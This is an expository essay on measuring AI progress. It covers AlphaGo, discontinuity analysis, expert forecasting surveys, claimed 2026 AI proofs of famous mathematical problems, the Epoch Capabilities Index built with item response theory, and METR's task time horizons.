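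The day before the match with Lee began, Brundage (2016) asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of this apparent leap would remain after allowing for three resources.

- *Hardware.* The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 processors, although one from Facebook used 64 graphics chips. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. A gap of 800 points means that the stronger side would score 99%. The smallest version was only slightly better than the best earlier programs.
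- *Effort.* AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people. Facebook's program had one or two.
- *Data.* AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, which may have given it an advantage over earlier programs.

Brundage also found that forecasts based on data had done better than the pessimists. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. Progress then slowed, and a forecast made in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the raw trend, but not obviously ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort. This was a judgement, because nobody had fitted such a trend.

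Adjusting for hardware can go too far. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains that faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method let them use the extra power. Subtracting all the gain from hardware would hide that method's contribution. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded with less computing power, which also shows that better methods mattered. Brundage's analysis shows that AlphaGo's victory alone is poor evidence of a leap in algorithms, but it doesn't rule one out.

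We also learn little from victories over champions about how fast programs were improving at the time, because a victory can follow either slow or fast progress. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman Go to 2017, more than 30 years after programs had surpassed human beginners. In chess, the same progression took about 49 years. On Atari games, by contrast, Brundage found that programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015 before surpassing it.

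### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, looked for sudden advances in the history of technology in general. It wanted to know how often they happen, as a guide to whether AI might make one. It defined a *discontinuity* as progress far above what the previous trend would have led people to expect, and measured it in years of progress at the old rate. If the last record was $y_0$ in year $t_0$, the new one is $y_1$ in year $t_1$, and the earlier trend rose by $r$ a year, the size is

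$$D=\frac{y_1-y_0}{r}-(t_1-t_0).$$

For exponential trends, $y$ is the logarithm of the record. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets the threshold at 10 years for a "moderate" discontinuity and 100 for a "large" one. A researcher then judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out. Oddly, because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once has no discontinuity.

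Suppose the longest program that an AI system could write without a mistake was 100 lines in 2000 and 200 lines in 2010, and that a new system wrote 1,500 lines in 2012. If the earlier trend was linear, at 10 lines a year, the new system made 130 years of progress in two years, a large discontinuity of 128 years. If the trend was exponential, doubling every ten years, the new system made 29 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity of 27 years. A missing record can also make two moderate discontinuities look like one large one. If a historian found a forgotten system from 2011 that wrote 700 lines, the 128-year discontinuity under the linear trend would become one of 49 years followed by one of about 14.

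The same sensitivity affects real cases. AI Impacts calculated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper, hyperbolic one.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends from 21 case studies.

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
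|---|---|---|
| Any of 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. But AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had suggested were sudden, so these figures are at best a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are.

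Neither of the study's two AI cases, chess and AlexNet, contains a jump of even ten years. AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest was 9.4 percentage points below the previous winner's. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 2.9 years. That estimate is very weak because it uses a single year's improvement as the whole earlier trend. Go would have been a more interesting test. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that described Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case, but the finished case studies don't include it.

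### Choosing the milestones afterwards

Anyone who compiles a list of milestones today already knows which projects succeeded. The list will include AlphaGo and leave out programs that were supposed to master Go in the 1990s and didn't. It will probably also have more entries for recent years, because people remember them better. As a result, breakthroughs can easily appear to be coming faster even if the pace hasn't changed.

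The AI effect, by contrast, makes progress towards "real" AI look slower than it was. Once a machine can do something, people often stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, so old achievements drop off the list. Changing one's mind about a task can be reasonable, though. Deep Blue could play chess and do almost nothing else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess required less general ability than many had thought. The Fields medallists made a similar argument about mathematics in 2026, when they called solving problems a proxy for understanding. But it is a mistake to drop a task from the record of what machines can do because it turned out to mean less than expected.

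Writing the list in advance, with a rule for deciding when each task counts as done, guards against both errors.

### What the surveyed experts got wrong

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible for AI. A task counted as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to try.

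Levermore (2023) checked the list in February 2023. He judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the tasks, with a range of 7 to 15 because several verdicts were debatable. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9. He also gave them a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

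The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long.

A forecaster who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done could also have scored 0.21, by answering 31% for each. The researchers were therefore good at predicting the overall pace, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. They probably had some idea, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks. His method also rounded most of their probabilities down, which may have made them look worse.

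Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers. The table gives the year by which each group thought a task had a 50% chance of being feasible. Except for the last outcome, the figures come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 grading of both surveys.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
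| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

The second group did far worse. By Alexander's count, AI had completed nine tasks by 2023, all earlier than the group had forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being completed so early. They predicted that AI would master poker in five years, although a program had already done so in 2019. The researchers had expected five of the tasks to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT achieved them about three months after the survey.

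Alexander suspects that many researchers said "about six years" to mean that a task was difficult but possible, rather than to forecast a date, and would have given the same answer in any year. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date moved about three years later between them. An answer given out of habit can look like foresight if the task happens to take six years. Wording also had a large effect. In 2016 the typical researcher gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, but when researchers were asked for the probability of this within ten years, the typical answer was 27.5%.

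Judgements about whether a milestone has been met are uncertain too. Alexander counted the history essay as done, but Levermore, in the same year, did not. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a task is "feasible", because a laboratory may be able to do something it has never tried or announced. A published list can also change what people work on. *Atari early* notes that the organisers of the *Angry Birds* contest, on their website, cited the survey as pressure to do better.

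Forecasters seem to do better over short periods and on measurable targets. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts registered in advance for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue. However, accuracy about the coming year is weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted 2025 about equally well.

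### The mathematical results of 2026

The forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of a top journal within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts still disagreed widely in 2025, when a quarter of one panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% and another quarter put it at only 30%.

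AI did both in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checkable version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

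These milestones are unusually strong because mathematicians chose the problems long before AI could attempt them, and a proof is either right or wrong. They show that AI can now do some mathematics that the best human specialists had failed to do, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody outside the companies knows how many other problems the same systems attempted.

Milestones also don't show how much people contributed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a research note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Cunningham and Rush warn that such accounts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. Earlier human work can also be overlooked.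 In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that settled half of another Millennium Prize problem, on quantum Yang–Mills theory. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said that the human work behind it had not received proper credit.

### Have discoveries accelerated?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the note in August, before any of the autumn's proofs. Cunningham and Rush gathered every public series of discoveries they could find, whether or not AI was involved, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They judged this from charts, without a formal test for a breakpoint. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the two researchers checked what they could.

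The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit. The table also gives a yearly pace, which assumes that reports continued at the same rate for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026, up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
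| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. A wider database showed 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second increase may eventually match the first.

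In mathematics, METR found a probable but modest acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint archive nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts don't measure discoveries, so lists of open problems are a better guide. Of the 100 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list, 13 had solutions dated from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in roughly the first seven months of 2026, counting one half-solved problem as a whole. At the old rate, about one in nine periods of that length would have three or more solutions by chance, so this is weak evidence of acceleration. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, the pace had slowed.

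METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or better algorithms. The strength of the chess engine Stockfish on fixed hardware has risen by about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried.

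METR considered the Millennium Prize list too sparse to show a trend. At that point mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems, in 2002–2003. Two more solutions followed between September and November 2026. If solutions had continued to arrive at random at about one every 26 years, the chance of two or more in the first eleven months of 2026 would have been about 1 in 1,600, or about 1 in 70 at five times that rate. METR had chosen January 2026 as the possible turning point before the two new solutions appeared, so the date was not picked to fit them. The pace of solving famous problems has almost certainly changed.

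Adding together the five established lists that METR used would not give a sound measure of progress. The total would count the Riemann hypothesis three times, because it is on three of the lists, and would omit the Unique Games Conjecture, which is on none of them.

### Discoveries per what?

A count of discoveries can rise because AI has become better at making them or because people are trying harder. Let $A$ be the number of attempts, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $q$ the share of successes that people publish. The number of discoveries that anyone can count is

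$$N=A\,p\,q .$$

Suppose that in 2025 human experts make 1,000 searches for software flaws, at $10,000 per search, and find 10. In 2026 people use AI to make 20,000 searches, at $100 per search, and find 80. All the finds are published.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | 10 | 80 | 8 times as many |
| Discoveries per attempt | 1% | 0.4% | Fell by 60% |
| Cost per discovery | $1,000,000 | $25,000 | Fell by 97.5% |

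Each search became less likely to succeed, so the count overstates progress on that measure. It also understates the fall in cost. For most purposes, cost is a better denominator than the number of attempts, because an attempt by a human expert is hardly comparable to one by a cheap program. A fair comparison would also hold problem difficulty fixed, since people tend to find the easy flaws first.

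METR couldn't make this correction because nobody publishes the spending figures. Cunningham and Rush suggest that vulnerabilities may have risen fastest simply because people spent so much looking for them. In April, for example, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing flaws. Cunningham and Rush also suggest that optimisation may look flat because $q$ is low there, since AI companies have good reason to keep faster training methods secret.

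Counts of research papers also need a denominator. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that the number of papers was rising fast, especially in AI, but that each paper didn't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems. Researchers were publishing more papers each, but mostly because papers had more co-authors, so the increase largely disappears when the credit for each paper is divided among its authors.

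Attention is a weaker explanation for the solutions to famous mathematical problems. The Riemann hypothesis had attracted some of the best mathematicians for more than 160 years, and a $1 million prize since 2000, so growing interest alone is unlikely to explain why it was solved in 2026. Greater spending on computing may still account for much of the change. Testing this would require companies to choose a list of problems in advance and publish what they spent on each, including those their models failed to solve.

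## How can many short-lived benchmarks be joined into one long series?

Famous theorems and championship matches come too rarely to give a steady record of progress. Benchmark scores are much more plentiful, but according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Old and new models therefore rarely have useful scores on the same test. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are far stronger than GPT-2, would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

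### Comparing models that share no test

Schools have a similar problem when students take different exams. Item response theory deals with it by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In a common version, a student with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P=\sigma\big(a_i(\theta-b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

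where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to whole benchmarks, using the share of correct answers instead of a pass or fail on each question. In their "Rosetta Stone" model, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability, so the slope is steep. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100% and is almost flat near both ends. The log-odds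 of the score follow a straight line, $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$.

Three invented models show how this links systems that never took the same test. Suppose that both tests have a slope of 4.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | Not taken | 50% |

A score of 88% is 2 in log-odds, and 12% is −2. The middle model is therefore 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 units more capable than the old one, and the new model is 0.5 units more capable than the middle one, so the new model is 1 unit ahead of the old one. But this comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If its developers had prepared it for the easy test and raised its score there to 95%, the estimated gap between the other two would grow to 1.24 units, even though neither had changed. Real benchmarks usually have many models in common, so one misleading score distorts the estimate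 less.

### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources with varying set-ups. The researchers left out most models from before 2023, because there were so few results for them, and any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would do little to link the benchmarks.

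A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the actual scores $s_{mb}$. In outline, it minimised

$$\sum_{m,b}\Big[s_{mb}-\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_k p_k^2 ,$$

where the $p_k$ are the numbers to estimate and $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, was 0.1. The first sum is ordinary least squares. The penalty discourages extreme values. Without it, a model with perfect marks on every test would fit better and better as its estimated capability rose towards infinity.

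The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between them. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, much as a thermometer scale needs a zero point and a size for each degree. That left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

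On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) has 2.65. The formula gives their expected scores on three invented tests, each with a slope of 4.

| Difficulty of test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 17% | 93% |
| 4 | Almost 0% | 0.4% |

The middle test clearly separates the models. On 1,000 questions from the easiest test, GPT-4 would make about two mistakes and GPT-5 probably none. A couple of errors in the answer key could hide that difference. The hardest test is nearly as uninformative, because GPT-5 would get only four or five of 1,000 questions right.

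### Half a unit a year

Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the best available at their release. A year's progress is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. Researchers can use such a series to estimate algorithmic progress, look for acceleration or predict the length of tasks that a model can complete.

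Ho and colleagues gave the model no release dates or training compute, so they did not build in the fairly straight trend over time. But the size of a unit of capability depends on the curve they chose. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either curve, and gains in capability that are equal under one may be unequal under the other.

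The model fit individual benchmarks well where there was enough data. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The estimated jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, yet people were generally less impressed by GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had already seen much of the improvement in models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few models from that period have enough scores. Extending the series backwards is unreliable for the same reason. Including data from before 2023 lowers the average pace to 0.42 units a year.

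### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. As of June 2026, it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and employed two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the index.

Epoch AI scales the ECI to convenient numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper estimated these models' capabilities at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points, and its trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year. The index has no true zero, so ratios between scores are not meaningful.

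The same gain in capability also raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (Chollet's abstract puzzles). A model whose capability score rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, whose slope is more than twice as steep. A sudden rise on one benchmark may therefore reflect a steep slope rather than a large gain in capability.

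GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since those models appeared. The frontier of non-reasoning models had advanced by 6 points a year.

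Later models have beaten the trend. Lee gives OpenAI's Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Extending the September trend to early November gives 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. The comparison is approximate because on 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index.

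### The Bayesian revision

Before the change, Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in each score by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the index. Some of the resulting ranges were very lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scored 143.8, with a 90% range of 140.5 to 157.8. The upper end was well above the score of any model available when Qwen3-Max came out.

The new version uses a Bayesian model, which starts with broad ranges of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope and narrows them to fit the data. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets researchers compare models directly. The computer draws thousands of complete sets of values consistent with the data. If model A is ahead of model B in 90% of the draws, there is a 90% probability that A is more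 capable, assuming the statistical model is right. Checking whether the two models' separate ranges overlap is a worse guide, because their errors are often linked. For instance, if a test that both took is harder than Epoch AI estimated, both scores should go up.

The revision also changed how the index treats noise. Least squares counts a five-point miss the same whether the expected score is 50% or 97%, although a five-point miss is much more surprising at 97%. In the Bayesian model, the standard deviation of a score around its expected value $\mu$ is

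$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the noise level of that benchmark. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which the model learns from the data, so erratic tests count for less.

*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise to calculate its sensitivity, meaning how precisely one score on it determines a model's ECI. The uncertainty is the noise divided by the steepness of the curve at that score. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1, a score of 50% locates a model to within about 1.9 ECI points either way (one standard deviation), but a score of 99% only to within about 9.6. A saturated test therefore loses its influence without anyone removing it from the index, so Epoch AI can keep old tests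 for what they show about old models.

Perfect scores are still a problem because the beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses for scores, doesn't allow exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on this choice. The weight of a high score depends on the logarithm of the share of wrong answers, which is −4.6 at 99%, −6.9 at 99.9% and −9.2 at 99.99%. The data can't determine which of these values to use for a perfect score. It would make more sense to let the limit depend on the length of the test, since 100% on 5,000 questions is much stronger evidence than 100% on 50.

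Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is defined as 130 and GPT-5's as 150, so neither has an uncertainty range. The range for any other model describes its position relative to these two.

### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, and began to include it in its system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) with Claude Mythos Preview. It adapted Epoch AI's code and used data on about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Questions in private benchmarks are less likely to leak into other companies' training data, and Anthropic can write harder questions whenever the old ones become too easy for its models.

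A score of 160 on one index may not mean the same as 160 on the other, even though both use the same formula. Few models have scores on both the private and the public tests, so the link between the indexes is weak, as it was in the invented example where everything depended on one middle model. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic published the results only as a hard-to-read plot, so anyone who wants the numbers has to measure them off the image.

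### Is one number enough?

All these indexes assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. If that were exactly true, a model that beat another on one benchmark would beat it on every benchmark, apart from noise.

The assumption is roughly right. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one category predicts its rank in another fairly well.

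However, correlations like these may exaggerate how unified the abilities are. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at most things, partly because developers have worked on all those things at once. A stricter test is whether models of the same generation have the same strengths.

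Ho and colleagues found that the *residuals*, the differences between actual scores and the scores their formula predicted, varied by developer rather than randomly. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models have to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

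Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same pattern in 2025 with a principal components analysis of nearly the same data. This technique finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which models differ most, then the one that explains most of the remaining differences, and so on. Two components explained most of the variation. The larger closely matched the single capability score. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", because models that scored high on it were good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

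Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Lee reports that Astra had a general score of 166 but scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher software engineering score, 167. At 14 points a year, that three-point lead equals about two and a half months of progress. Differences of this size can reverse the order of two close rivals, but they are small compared with the 40 points between GPT-4 and Astra. The general score is therefore much better suited to showing progress over several years than to picking the best model in a given month.

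More dimensions give a fuller picture but need more data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. It also adds scores for several groups of people. By summer 2026, models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence. A single index would average over this difference. However, four of the model's ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates when AI would overtake some groups by a few months to years.

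### How the choice of tests shapes the trend

The method gives each benchmark's average score the same weight, however many questions the benchmark contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight. Suppose a model scores 70% on test A and 50% on test B, and the tests have the same difficulty and a slope of 4. The least-squares fit, ignoring the penalty, gives an expected score of 60% on both. If someone publishes the two halves of A as separate tests and the model gets 70% on each, the expected score rises to 63.3%, even though the model's answers are the same. This raises the model's estimated capability by 0.035 units, or about three weeks of frontier progress.

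Full item response theory avoids this by using results on individual questions, so each question counts once however people group them. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question. The same weakness probably makes the uncertainty ranges too narrow, because the model treats two mathematics benchmarks with similar questions as twice as much independent evidence as one, when they provide less than that.

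A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate because nearly all models do badly on it at first. Their scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where very different difficulties fit almost equally well. If GPT-5 scores 2% on a new test, the test's difficulty is 3.6 if its slope is 4, but 4.6 if its slope is 2. At 0.55 units a year, that difference equals almost two years of progress. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high. Better models will eventually get middling scores and make the difficulty clearer, but until then the estimate is not a reliable way to predict when AI will master the test. Because Epoch AI fits all the results together, new results can also slightly change the scores of old models that nobody has retested.

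Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, to see how much the trend depended on particular ones. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks was responsible for the trend.

They also checked whether developers had inflated their scores by practising for the tests or reporting only flattering results. They compared recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random groupings of benchmarks often gave differences of a similar size. This is some evidence that the average level of capability was not inflated, but weaker evidence about the slope, because practice could have become more common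 over the years.

Dropping benchmarks at random also can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI prefers tests that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out tests that rank models by head-to-head votes because the index needs scores between 0 and 1. A highly specialised system can get a low score even if it is excellent at its own job.

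The formula adds to the bias. If new models do no better than old ones on a benchmark, its fitted curve is nearly flat, so it has almost no effect on any model's capability score. A skill on which AI has stopped improving would therefore hardly slow the index, which mainly reflects the abilities that have improved together.

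## Can progress be measured by the length of tasks AI completes?

METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work, which means more than a ten-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to readers who don't know the index's scale. METR's chart of these horizons is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

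### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest 66 were single steps in software work that took people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from the HCAST set, took from a minute to about 30 hours. They included looking up a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute), fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The other seven, from the RE-Bench set, were machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours.

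Skilled people then did most of the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Next they ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks and measured how often each model succeeded.

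Finally, they fitted a curve for each model. If a task takes people time $t$, the model's chance of success is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

The chance of success is 50% when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The method resembles item response theory, except that it uses the time humans take instead of an estimated difficulty.

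Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20 of 100 attempts at 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall sixteenfold as the tasks get sixteen times longer, so $\beta$ is 1 and the odds are $h/t$. Odds of 4 at 15 minutes give a horizon of 60 minutes, and the curve then predicts the success rate at other task lengths.

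| Human time | 4 min | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, here 15 minutes. Real results never fall exactly on such a curve, so a computer finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

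Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. A review of the published paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, as two seconds. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings in six years. Across all the models, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but followed a similar trend. Extending the trend, they projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

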